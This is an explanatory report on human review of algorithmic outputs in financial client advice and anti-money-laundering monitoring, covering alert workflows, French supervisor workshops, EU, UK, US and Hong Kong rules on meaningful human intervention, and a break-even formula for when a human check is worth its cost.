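# Human Checks on Algorithmic Client Advice and Anti-Money-Laundering Decisions

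## How algorithms are used in client advice and money-laundering monitoring

Banks, insurers and investment firms use algorithms to advise clients on investments and insurance, and to search customers' transactions for signs of money laundering or terrorist financing. Staff once did this work by hand. Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through accounts, companies or purchases until they look like legitimate income. Terrorist financing means collecting or moving money for terrorist acts, even if the money comes from a lawful source. Most countries require financial firms to know who their customers are, monitor their transactions and report suspicions. Regulators call these duties anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism, or AML-CFT. The central duty in client advice is suitability, which means that a recommendation must fit the client's aims, finances,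 knowledge and tolerance of risk.

Algorithms can be wrong in both client advice and money-laundering monitoring. A common safeguard is human-in-the-loop verification, in which a person examines the output and can change or reject it before it takes effect.

France's banking and insurance supervisor, the ACPR, began to look at the two areas together in 2018, when it set up a task force of firms and public bodies. *Intelligence artificielle* (Fliche and Yang, 2018) reported that some firms wanted to keep a person checking the algorithm's results, particularly in client advice and in anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing (AML-CFT), because both are sensitive for regulators and for business. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020) described workshops that the ACPR then held with a few volunteer firms on AML-CFT, credit models and customer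 protection. The firms were introducing machine learning models, which learn patterns from past data instead of following rules written by staff, and the workshops examined what was left for people to do.

### From a transaction to a report

The AML-CFT process begins when a customer opens an account and the firm records their identity, occupation, income and expected use of the account. Monitoring software then examines the transactions. In the simplest systems, staff write a rule, such as "flag cash deposits above $10,000". FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use, explains that such a rule fails because people who want to avoid attention often deposit slightly less than the limit. More complex systems combine many rules, or compare a customer's behaviour with their own history and with the behaviour of similar customers.

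The software often gives its result as a score. A score above a set threshold produces an alert, a notice that a transaction or customer may be suspicious. Alerts also come from people, for example a cashier who notices something odd or a police officer who asks about an account. An analyst then reads the customer's file and looks for an innocent explanation. FFIEC gives the examples of a house sale, an inheritance or a gift, which can put a large and unusual sum into an account.

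If the analyst finds an explanation, they close the alert. Otherwise it becomes a case, and a senior employee or a committee decides whether to send a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the national financial intelligence unit, the public body that collects these reports. The firm needs only a suspicion, not proof of a crime, and law enforcement investigates. The French unit, Tracfin, received over 211,000 reports of suspicious transactions in 2024, according to *211K Suspicious Transaction Reports Filed In France In 2024* (McLoone, 2025).

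Many banks divide their analysts into two levels. At one bank in the ACPR's workshops, alerts above a lower threshold went to level 1 analysts in the branches, and alerts above a higher threshold went to level 2 analysts, who deal with Tracfin. Machine learning now often helps to sort alerts. Its most common use is to rank them and filter out those that analysts are unlikely to escalate, according to the ACPR's *Atelier « Lutte contre le blanchiment et le financement du terrorisme (LCB-FT) »* (2025), a presentation to the industry. The ACPR also thought large language models, AI systems that produce text, could draft suspicious activity reports.

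### From a questionnaire to a recommendation

Investment advice starts with a questionnaire. The client states what the money is for, when they will need it, what they earn, own and owe, which products they have used before and how they would react to a loss. The software adds up the answers and assigns a risk profile, such as "cautious" or "adventurous". Each profile has its own mix of investments, with more bonds for cautious clients and more shares for adventurous ones.

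An error at either step affects the advice the client receives. Suppose a client wants to buy a flat in two years and says they would stay calm if their investments lost a fifth of their value. A formula that gives many points for calmness and few for the short horizon may recommend shares to someone who has little time to wait for prices to recover.

An adviser presents the algorithm's recommendation to the client, or the client reads it on a screen. A robo-adviser is an online service that uses algorithms to recommend or manage investments.

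Insurance advice starts from the client's needs instead of a risk profile. The ACPR's customer-protection workshop studied an insurer that prefilled home-insurance quotes for people who already held another policy, such as car insurance. The models used addresses, neighbourhood statistics and building data to predict whether the customer lived in a house or a flat, whether they owned it, how many rooms it had, whether they wanted cover for valuables and when the home was built. Dupont and colleagues report that 90% of predictions were correct for the first three items, allowing an error of one room. When the quote opened, a window told the customer to check the information and correct it.

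| Workflow | Step | Check a person can make |
|---|---|---|
| AML-CFT | Customer data | Staff verify identity and correct the record |
| AML-CFT | Rules or model | Specialists and compliance staff test the rules, data and thresholds |
| AML-CFT | Alert | An analyst closes or escalates it |
| AML-CFT | Case | A second analyst re-examines the evidence |
| AML-CFT | Report | A senior employee or committee decides whether to file |
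| Advice | Questionnaire | An adviser queries answers that contradict each other |
| Advice | Risk profile | The adviser or the client compares it with the client's situation |
| Advice | Recommendation | The adviser changes or rejects it before the client sees it |
| Advice | Delivery | The client asks questions, corrects the data or refuses |
| Advice | After the sale | A reviewer examines a sample of client files |

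### Why most alerts are false

A false positive is an innocent case that the system flags, and a false negative is a suspicious case that it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Most alerts are false positives even when the system is good, because laundering is rare. A hypothetical bank processes 1,000,000 transactions a month, of which 100 involve laundering. Its system flags 90 of these, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent transactions, which is 9,999. The analysts therefore receive 10,089 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred concerns laundering. If the bank cut the rate of false alarms to 0.1% and still caught the same 90, the analysts would receive about 1,090 alerts, of which about one in twelve would be real.

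In the first version of the example, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right more than 99% of the time but would let all 90 flagged launderers through. The share of correct decisions is therefore a poor measure of an analyst's work.

The same arithmetic makes missed cases hard to find. Ten laundering transactions remain among the 989,911 that raised no alert, or about one in 99,000. One bank in the workshops decided not to look for missed cases because its AI team judged that any sample with enough of them would be too large to review. Lowering the threshold, or sending analysts a fixed number of the most suspicious cases, would probably also have meant too much extra work.

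Real banks also have no list showing which transactions were really laundering. They know only which alerts their analysts found suspicious, and FFIEC calls the decision to file a report "an inherently subjective judgment". After the same bank added a machine-learning model alongside its rules, the share of alerts that ended in a SAR doubled. The model's additional alerts went straight to level 2 and increased the workload there, and the higher share did not show how much laundering the bank still missed. The rules alone appear to have missed a good deal, because they had given a score of zero to a significant portion of the alerts that staff raised by hand and later confirmed.

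Advice can go wrong in comparable ways, since a firm can recommend an unsuitable product or withhold a suitable one, but these errors need not be rare. The home insurer at first ticked the option to insure valuables in every quote, and 60% of customers unticked it. The insurer then used the model's prediction to decide whether to tick the box. Some of the customers who had left it ticked probably wanted the cover and others probably never looked, but the 60% figure doesn't show how many were in each group.

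### How errors come to light

A wrong recommendation affects a known client, who has a contract and can complain, though the complaint may come years later. An unsuitable portfolio can look fine while markets rise, and the client may discover the problem only when prices fall or they need the money. Investment results are also an unreliable guide to suitability, because even a suitable portfolio can lose money.

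With the home-insurance quotes, too, a wrong number of rooms does no visible harm until the customer makes a claim. Dupont and colleagues warn that if the customer fails to correct a prediction error, it becomes a false declaration, even if unintentional, and that the insurer may then be accused of failing in its duty to advise.

Usually nobody complains when a bank misses laundering, because the launderer has no reason to and the bank sees an ordinary payment. FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction that passes through it. Supervisors find some of the missed cases when they look at the same data. Plenitude Consulting's *ACPR publishes 2024 annual report* counts 35 on-site inspections in 2024 and 315 reports that the ACPR passed on, after inspections, about cases that firms had not reported.

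Other missed cases come to light because a victim acts. The ACPR asked 13 firms about 650 customers whose accounts had received transfers that the senders later tried to recall as fraudulent. It found that the first alert came from inside the firm for 65% of the accounts, and from outside for the rest, for example through a recall request or a court order. Bribery and drug dealing rarely involve a victim who wants the money back, so missed cases of laundering from those crimes are more likely to stay hidden.

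Wrongly suspected customers cannot correct the error either. US rules forbid a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it, and many other countries have similar bans. The bank may ask a customer where money came from, but the customer cannot contest a report they do not know about. An AML-CFT team therefore cannot rely on customers as a last check, as the home insurer could.

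### Checking before, afterwards and across the whole system

The most direct form of human control is to check an output before it takes effect. Another bank in the ACPR's workshops did this for sanctions screening, where software compares the names in payment messages with lists of people whose assets the state has frozen. Level-2 analysts could release the payment, reject it, or refer a possible namesake to the authorities. The bank was experimenting with a neural network, a type of machine-learning model, that sent the most sensitive alerts straight to level 2. This reduced the level-1 workload by about 10%. The model only affected who saw an alert first, and a person still made the decision. If the model missed a sensitive alert, the alert went through level 1 first, which took longer.

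With automatic closure, where the system dismisses an alert without a person looking at it, a similar mistake would end the matter.

Sampling afterwards means reviewing some outputs once they have taken effect, to estimate how often the system is wrong. A firm can take a few dozen completed recommendations from its client files each month and judge whether they fitted the client. This comes too late for a client who has already lost money, but it can reveal a pattern in time to help later clients. The sanctions-screening bank did something similar by having some level-1 analysts keep labelling transactions by hand in parallel with the model. Dupont and colleagues explain that when a model replaces some of the analysts, nobody sees the transactions that raise no alert, and the bank gradually loses its ability to estimate false negatives. The hand labels also gave the model new data to learn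 from.

Supervising the system as a whole means examining its data, rules, thresholds and error rates, and changing it or switching it off if necessary. FFIEC expects someone independent to validate that a bank's monitoring system detects potentially suspicious activity. Without effective supervision, a system can miss such activity. For example, the ACPR fined the French bank Banque Delubac €600,000 in part because its automated monitoring did not take account of all the information needed to detect unusual operations, according to WorldECR's *French regulator fines Banque Delubac €600,000 for anti-money laundering failures* (2025). Reading alerts more carefully could not have fixed this, because the system may never have flagged the cases in question.

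The phrase "human in the loop" sometimes refers to this wider supervision. Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues (2020) use it in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* for a scheme in which regulators hold individual managers responsible for a firm's AI, with independent review committees in some cases. Such a manager might never see an alert or recommendation.

A firm usually needs more than case-by-case checking, because some errors can't be seen in a single case. Fliche and Yang noted that a reviewer can spot an obvious mistake but is less well equipped to spot a subtle, recurring bias. For example, an advice algorithm might give every client over 60 a risk profile that is one level too high. Each recommendation may look reasonable to the adviser who reads it, and the error becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of clients.

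### What the ACPR said about reviewers and explanations

Dupont and colleagues want staff who review an algorithm's output to remain independent of it, because they can catch obvious errors and their corrections can improve the model. They also warn that a reviewer may take on more personal responsibility by contradicting the algorithm than by confirming it, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A reviewer may also explain a result with a plausible reason unrelated to how the algorithm reached it. An adviser who does this misleads the client and hides a weakness that the firm should know about. The paper therefore recommends that staff not define or word the algorithm's explanations. These are a financial supervisor's judgements, based on workshops with a handful of volunteer firms, and the workshops did not measure how many errors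 the reviewers caught.

The paper's best-known contribution is a scale of four levels of explanation:

1. Observation: what the algorithm is for, and how its outputs vary with its inputs.
2. Justification: why it produced a particular result.
3. Approximation: how it works, as far as analysts can infer from the model's structure and from tools that probe it.
4. Replication: proof that it works correctly, through line-by-line review of the code, the data and the model's parameters.

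The right level of explanation depends on who receives it and how serious an error would be. For asset-freezing alerts, the paper suggests level 1 for the analyst, level 2 for internal control and level 3 for an auditor. The analyst gets the least detail because the task is to compare a name with a list, so the reason for the alert hardly matters. For a prefilled insurance quote, the paper suggests level 2 for the customer and level 3 for the staff who check compliance.

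The analyst's level 1 is hard to apply to suspicious activity, where there is no list to consult. At the bank that was looking for suspicious transactions, compliance staff used explanations to decide whether to drop or confirm an alert. Simple tables showing how much each variable contributed to the score were inadequate, so the bank had to build a clearer display.

*The ACPR's guidelines on explainability* (2020), a commentary by a researcher at the engineering school Télécom Paris, argues that the ACPR's scale gives too little explanation to the people an algorithm affects. It cites a Dutch court's finding that individuals have a right to understand how a model affects them, and says the ACPR offers consumers only the lowest level of explanation. The ACPR paper does suggest level 1 for a customer who receives a compensation offer on a claim, but it suggests level 2 for insurance quotes.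 The objection is stronger in sanctions screening, where Dupont and colleagues see no requirement to explain the algorithm's decisions to the person whose payment it has flagged.

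## Which decisions the rules reserve for a person

Financial law rarely requires a person to check every output of an algorithm. The clearest exception is the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. Until then, the main EU rules are in a directive that each country has put into national law.

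Article 76(5) of the regulation allows firms to make decisions with automated processes, including AI systems, on certain conditions. The data must come from customer due diligence, the checks that establish who a customer is and whether their transactions fit what the firm knows about them. The customer can usually obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it. For some decisions the regulation also requires "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". These are decisions to:

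- accept or refuse a customer, or keep an existing one
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning a one-off transaction for someone who has no lasting relationship with the firm
- increase or reduce the extent of due diligence.

The list includes decisions in the customer's favour. A bank that uses software to move low-risk customers to lighter checks needs a person in that process, just as it does when it uses software to request proof of where a customer's money came from.

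Read literally, the rule requires meaningful human intervention in every approval, which could be expensive for online banks that approve most applications within minutes. A bank might reply that its staff intervene enough if they set the criteria, watch the results and handle doubtful applications. The regulation does not specify when the person must act, so there is some room for this argument. But the rule's stated purpose is to ensure the accuracy of "such a decision", which suggests that a person should look at each case.

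*How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*, published by the IAPP, a trade body for privacy professionals, discusses Article 76 under the heading "Automated processing requires human oversight". The obligation is narrower than that heading suggests, because Article 76(5) requires human intervention only for the decisions it lists.

### Closing alerts, blocking payments and sending reports

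The list of decisions reserved for a person does not include closing or ranking alerts or setting a threshold. It also leaves out blocking a payment by an existing customer, because its item on transactions covers only occasional ones. A bank could therefore argue that its software may dismiss alerts without a person's involvement, provided the software uses only due-diligence data.

Closing an alert is arguably on the list too, because the list covers decisions to keep a customer and a bank that closes an alert does in effect keep the customer. This reading seems strained for ordinary alerts, because every uneventful day on an account would then count as a decision. It is stronger when the alert directly raises the question of whether to keep the customer, for example when the bank's policy is to reconsider the relationship after three alerts in a month.

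Other articles limit automatic closure without forbidding it. Under Article 69, a firm must assess its customers' transactions against any relevant fact it knows. Under Article 77, it must record each assessment, including the information it considered and the result, whether or not it sends a report. Software can write this record, but a low score alone would probably not be enough, because it would not show which facts the firm had considered.

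Supervisors may also expect more than the list requires. In *The Role of Technology in Enhancing Financial Crime Prevention*, Scicluna (2026) wrote for Malta's financial regulator that firms using AI against financial crime need meaningful human oversight, and did not limit this to accepting or refusing customers.

The regulation requires a person, the firm's compliance officer, to send the report to the financial intelligence unit. It does not specify how much of the case the officer must read before sending it, so an officer who forwards a hundred AI-drafted reports in an afternoon may comply with the wording and still catch few mistakes.

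It has a separate rule for firms that pool information about high-risk customers. These firms may share information generated by AI or other algorithms only if the process was under "adequate human oversight". A firm that receives the information must assess it before using it in a decision that affects the customer. One bank's false alarm could otherwise lead several banks to refuse the same person.

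### What the customer can find out

A customer's right to an explanation and a challenge does not cover suspicion reports. Article 73 forbids the firm even to reveal that it has assessed the customer's transactions for suspicion, or that it may carry out a money-laundering analysis.

Suppose a bank reports a customer as suspicious and then closes the account. The closure is on the list of decisions that require human intervention, and the customer may ask for the reasons. But the bank cannot mention its suspicion. It might cite a contract term that lets it end the relationship with notice, which gives the customer little to challenge. The employee who reviews the closure therefore has to look for errors such as mistaken identity.

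The exception removes only the explanation and the challenge. A person must still intervene, so a bank cannot close accounts automatically just because it has sent a report.

### Data-protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to both client advice and AML-CFT. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards.

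When a firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The GDPR therefore often allows a firm to provide the human check after the decision, and only if the customer asks. The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation requires the firm to provide human intervention even if nobody asks.

Closing an account can easily be serious enough to fall under Article 22. *Automated decisions under the GDPR and the AI Act*, an article in the business magazine Financier Worldwide, gives it as an example, along with withholding financial products. An alert on its own probably isn't serious enough, because the customer loses nothing while an analyst reads the file. A recommendation that the client is free to ignore usually isn't either. A service that trades on the client's behalf without asking each time is closer to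 the threshold, though the client will usually have agreed to it in a contract.

Firms cannot avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who always follows the score. The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

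The court was concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender did not know how the score worked and the agency would have had no duty to explain it. The same gap could arise when a bank buys customer risk scores from a software company. If the bank refuses nearly everyone above a certain score, the software company may be making automated decisions in the legal sense, even though a bank employee signs each refusal. But the ruling was about credit, and the court did not consider money-laundering scores.

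In 2025 the same court ruled on what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check, and the court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A formula would not have been enough, because she could not have used it to understand or contest the result. A bank that explains a refusal by listing model variables would have the same problem.

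### What counts as meaningful

Neither the GDPR nor the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation defines meaningful human intervention, and Article 76 does not instruct any authority to define it. The most widely used description comes from joint guidelines on automated decisions that the EU's national data-protection authorities issued in 2018. Under these guidelines, the check should be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the algorithm's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

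In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach to Uber, which had shut drivers out of their accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the staff had. A bank that closes accounts after a fraud or laundering alert could face the same demand for evidence, and a log showing that an employee clicked "approve" would not meet it. Financier Worldwide similarly considers rubber-stamping unlikely to satisfy the GDPR.

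The guidelines and the case law imply that a reviewer needs the authority to reverse the output, the knowledge to judge it, access to the underlying facts, and a real effect on the outcome. It remains unclear how long a review should take and how many reversals a firm should expect. A reviewer who agrees with the algorithm in 99 cases out of 100 may not be paying attention, or the algorithm may be right that often.

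One objection is that this makes the word "meaningful" too vague to be a legal standard. A bank cannot know in advance whether its supervisor will accept three minutes per refused application, and supervisors in different countries may disagree. A vague duty also encourages firms to choose the cheapest arrangement they can defend. Courts usually clarify such standards over time, but they need cases to do so, and a customer who does not know that a laundering alert led to the closure of their account is unlikely to bring one.

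One objection to a fixed minimum review time is that the decisions differ too much. A reviewer may need only seconds to see that a refused applicant and a wanted criminal were born 40 years apart. Deciding whether to keep a company with owners in five countries may take days. A minimum of ten minutes per case would waste time on the applicant and wrongly suggest that ten minutes was enough for the company. Firms could also meet the rule by leaving the file open until the ten minutes were up.

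The reply is convincing on the length of a review but weaker on evidence. Supervisors could let firms choose their methods and still require them to show that reviewers catch errors. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, an academic article from December 2024, similarly argues that human oversight may fail to protect people unless somebody keeps assessing whether it works.

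The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law and treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The act leaves that phrase open, but the government can specify by regulation whether particular cases qualify. The act also makes automated decisions easier to use, except those that rely on especially sensitive data such as health records. Firms must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

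### The AI Act and its high-risk list

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets detailed rules on human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the maker must design such a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. A firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

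Two financial uses are on the high-risk list. One is evaluating a person's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, unless the purpose is to detect financial fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply the list to money-laundering monitoring and advice.

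Anti-money-laundering systems are normally outside the list, because a system that looks for laundering does not usually judge whether somebody can repay a loan. The Commission also refuses to apply the exception for fraud detection to them, which is consistent because an exception matters only to a system that would otherwise be on the list. This changes if the system is functionally linked to credit scoring and the firm intends to use it for both purposes.

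A bank might want to do this because a customer's transactions can reveal both laundering and money troubles. However, Article 76(4) of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation also forbids firms to process personal data for commercial purposes if they hold it on the basis of that regulation.

Investment advice is also largely outside the list. The Commission does not regard buying shares and other securities as an essential private service, the kind of service the credit-scoring rule protects. It also says the rule does not cover tools that assess whether a product suits a customer, as long as they play no part in judging creditworthiness. The life and health insurance category excludes home and car insurance, as well as insurance-based investment products. The prefilled home-insurance quotes in the ACPR's workshop would therefore not be high-risk.

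Pensions are less clear. The Commission includes personal pension products to the extent that they can significantly affect someone's livelihood in old age. The category still covers only risk assessment and pricing, so software that sets a client's pension premium could be high-risk, but software that suggests a pension plan probably is not.

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list, because the Commission looks at what the system is for. Human involvement can help only through a separate exemption for limited tasks, such as preparatory work for an assessment or improving something a person has already done. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means evaluating them by automated processing of their personal data, as credit scoring does.

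A company that uses a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk purpose may take on the legal duties of the system's provider, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis. For example, a bank might license a large language model to summarise alerts, and a loan officer might then ask it to assess a borrower. The alert summaries would normally remain outside the high-risk list, but the borrower assessment would fall within it.

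The Commission released these draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. DLA Piper notes that even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the act.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for systems on this list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already on the market before its date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, unless it is intended for use by public authorities. A private bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system for years without meeting Article 14.

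Even when anti-money-laundering and advice systems are not high-risk, firms must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with them, taking account of the staff's knowledge and the people the system affects. A bank, for example, must do something to help its analysts understand the software that ranks their alerts. The Omnibus weakened this duty and made clear that firms need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

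### Suitability rules for advice

The EU's investment rules do not require a person to approve each recommendation, so a robo-adviser can legally operate without human advisers. The firm is still responsible for the suitability of its advice. Under the detailed rules that accompany MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, using an automated or semi-automated system does not reduce that responsibility. The rules for insurance-based investment products have a similar provision.

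The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator, expects checks on the system as a whole. Under its suitability guidelines, firms should test their algorithms, have enough people and technology to review the advice in good time, and suspend the service if an error is likely to produce unsuitable advice. They should also tell clients how far people are involved and whether clients can speak to one. These expectations leave a firm free to review only a sample of recommendations. In a 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, ESMA added that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

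The UK kept the EU's rule on responsibility for automated advice after Brexit. Its Financial Conduct Authority also expects firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Neither rule requires a person to approve every automated recommendation.

Hong Kong is stricter about generative AI. In a November 2024 circular on AI language models, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) treats their use for investment advice, recommendations or research as high-risk. For these uses, it expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user, which amounts to checking every output. The SFC's concern is hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements that sound plausible.

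A check for factual accuracy is narrower than a check for suitability. A reviewer could confirm a fund's fees, past returns and risk rating and still miss that the client needs the money next year. The firm's other duties require it to assess suitability. The circular covers only language models, so a robo-adviser that calculates portfolios by formula is not subject to this check.

Canada's securities regulators took a position close to Hong Kong's in Staff Notice 11-348, published in December 2024. The notice explains how existing law applies to AI and creates no new rules. Staff accepted that AI can support advisers, but thought it unlikely that a firm could reliably meet its duties to clients if an AI system made investment decisions in place of a person. They based that judgement on the technology of the time, which has improved a great deal since, although improvement alone does not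 solve the problem of explaining a decision to a client or a supervisor.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers in the United States, reminded them in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (June 2024) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker must have a system for supervising its business, and a qualified supervisor must review its transactions. Firms may base this review on risk, so the supervisor need not examine each transaction in detail. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires the investment advisers it oversees, including most robo-advisers, to act in the client's best interest, whether or not a person has approved the recommendation.

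These countries differ partly in when a person reviews the advice. Hong Kong's reviewer can stop a false statement before the client reads it. A European or American firm that samples its advice may find the same statement weeks later, after dozens of clients have acted on it. A firm that checks every output in advance still needs to compare files afterwards, because a recurring bias may not show in any single recommendation.

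### Money-laundering decisions in the United States and the UK

US law has no list like the one in Article 76(5). Banks must report transactions that they know, suspect or have reason to suspect involve laundering, but the reporting rule does not specify whether a person or a program must form the suspicion. Under their manual, examiners expect a bank to give an individual or a committee the authority to make the final decision on filing a suspicious activity report, but they do not expect the same for every alert.

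In October 2025 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US financial intelligence unit, and the federal banking regulators issued guidance on decisions not to file a suspicious activity report. Under the guidance, banks do not have to document these decisions. If a bank chooses to do so, a short statement will be enough in most cases, although a complicated case may need more. Banks had often written long explanations for closing cases, partly to protect themselves from criticism by examiners.

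The guidance should save time, but it may also make errors harder to find. Suppose an analyst closes a case because the customer sold a house, and the file contains only the words "no suspicion". A second reviewer cannot tell whether the analyst saw the sale contract or accepted the customer's word. The record is also less useful for training a machine-learning model to recognize good explanations. A bank can avoid these problems by asking for one sentence giving the reason and the evidence, which is still far shorter than the old explanations.

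An international bank cannot adopt the US approach everywhere. From July 2027 its European business must record every assessment, including those that do not lead to a report. The bank must normally keep these records for five years after the client relationship ends.

Under UK law, a nominated officer appointed by the firm decides whether to report suspected money laundering. Staff send their suspicions to the officer in internal reports. The officer must consider each report against the information the firm holds and decide whether it gives rise to knowledge or suspicion of laundering. This duty begins when a report reaches the officer. If software has already closed the alert, the officer receives no report and never makes the human decision that the law requires.

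The table separates binding rules from supervisors' expectations, because a firm that ignores guidance may still be able to show that it met the law another way.

| Decision | Jurisdiction | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, refuse or keep a customer | EU, from July 2027 | Yes, the law requires meaningful human intervention |
| Carry out or refuse an occasional transaction | EU, from July 2027 | Yes, as above |
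| Increase or reduce due diligence | EU, from July 2027 | Yes, as above |
| Block an existing customer's payment | EU, from July 2027 | Not mentioned in Article 76(5); the GDPR may apply |
| Close an alert | EU, from July 2027 | Not mentioned; the firm must record its assessment |
| Close an alert | US | Not mentioned |
| Send a suspicion report | EU, from July 2027 | The compliance officer must send it |
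| Decide whether to report a suspicion | UK | Yes, the nominated officer decides on internal reports |
| Decide whether to file a report | US | Supervisors expect a person or committee to decide |
| Refuse credit by automated decision | EU | The customer can usually ask for a person; AI Act oversight rules start in December 2027 |
| Recommend an investment | EU and UK | No; the firm may review samples |
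| Recommend an investment using a language model | Hong Kong | Guidance expects a person to check the facts first |
| Make investment decisions for a client | Canada | Staff guidance expects a person to remain involved |
| Recommend an investment | US brokers | No; supervisors may review transactions according to risk |

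## Working out whether a human check is worth its cost

Where the law does not require a person to decide, a firm can choose whether staff should check an algorithm's output. A check takes staff time and delays the client, and the reviewer may miss an error or introduce a new one. It is worth doing if the losses it prevents exceed its total cost.

The calculation needs seven quantities:

- e: the chance that the output is wrong
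- d: the correction rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right
- f: the spoiling rate, the share of right outputs that the reviewer makes wrong
- L: the loss from a wrong output that nobody corrects
- M: the loss from spoiling a right output
- c: the cost of the reviewer's time
- w: the cost of the delay

The output is wrong with probability e, and the reviewer then corrects it with probability d, so a check prevents an average loss of e × d × L. The output is right with probability 1 − e, and the reviewer then spoils it with probability f, so a check also causes an average loss of (1 − e) × f × M. The firm pays c and w every time, even if the check changes nothing. A check therefore pays when:

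e × d × L > (1 − e) × f × M + c + w

Collecting the terms that contain e on the left gives e × (dL + fM) > fM + c + w. Dividing by the bracket gives the break-even error chance, e*:

e* = (fM + c + w) / (dL + fM)

A check is worth its cost when the output's chance of being wrong is above e*. If c + w is larger than dL, e* is above 100% and no check is worth its cost, however often the algorithm is wrong. For example, if a review costs €50, an error costs €200 and the reviewer corrects a fifth of the errors, a check saves at most €40, which is less than the review costs.

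### An example from investment advice

Suppose an adviser reviews each recommendation that a firm's software produces before the client sees it. A wrong recommendation costs €2,000, whether the software or the adviser introduced the error. The adviser corrects half of the wrong recommendations and replaces 2% of the right ones with wrong ones. Each review takes €30 of the adviser's time, and the delay costs €5. The review breaks even when the software's chance of error is (40 + 30 + 5) / (1,000 + 40), or 7.2%.

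If 10% of recommendations are wrong, each check prevents an average loss of €100 and costs €71, of which €36 comes from reviewers spoiling correct recommendations. If 5% are wrong, a check prevents an average loss of €50 and costs €73, so the firm does better without it.

The table changes only the reviewer and keeps the same losses and costs.

| Reviewer | Corrects (d) | Spoils (f) | Break-even error chance |
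|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 0% | 1.75% |
| The adviser in the example | 50% | 2% | 7.2% |
| Misses most errors | 20% | 2% | 17.0% |
| Changes too many right answers | 50% | 10% | 19.6% |
| Does both | 20% | 10% | 39.2% |

Right answers usually far outnumber wrong ones, so a reviewer who corrects half of the errors but changes one right answer in ten to a wrong one is worth less than a reviewer who corrects only a fifth of the errors and rarely makes a right answer wrong. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the first reviewer corrects 50 of them but makes 90 of the 900 right ones wrong. Clients then receive 140 wrong recommendations instead of 100, and the firm has paid for 1,000 reviews.

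Speeding up this reviewer enough to halve the cost of the review to €15 would lower the break-even only from 19.6% to 18.3%, while halving the spoiling rate would lower it to 12.3%. A firm therefore needs to know both d and f, which it can measure only on cases whose right answer it knows.

The chance of error also varies between cases, so a decision based on the average can be wrong for many of them. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 recommendations have a 2% chance of being wrong and the other 100 have a 20% chance, perhaps because those clients gave contradictory answers. The average is 3.8%, so checking every recommendation loses about €35,500, while checking only the 100 doubtful ones gains €13,300.

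### Choosing which cases to hand over

The idea of passing on doubtful cases comes from pattern recognition, the study of how machines classify things such as printed characters. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that may refuse to classify a case. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, the system should refuse a case when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the cost of refusing.

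If the cost of abstaining covers only time and delay, Chow's rule is the formula above with a perfect reviewer (d = 1 and f = 0). In the advice example, the firm would then check every recommendation with more than a 1.75% chance of being wrong. With the real adviser, the firm would lose money on average by checking recommendations with a 1.75% to 7.2% chance of being wrong.

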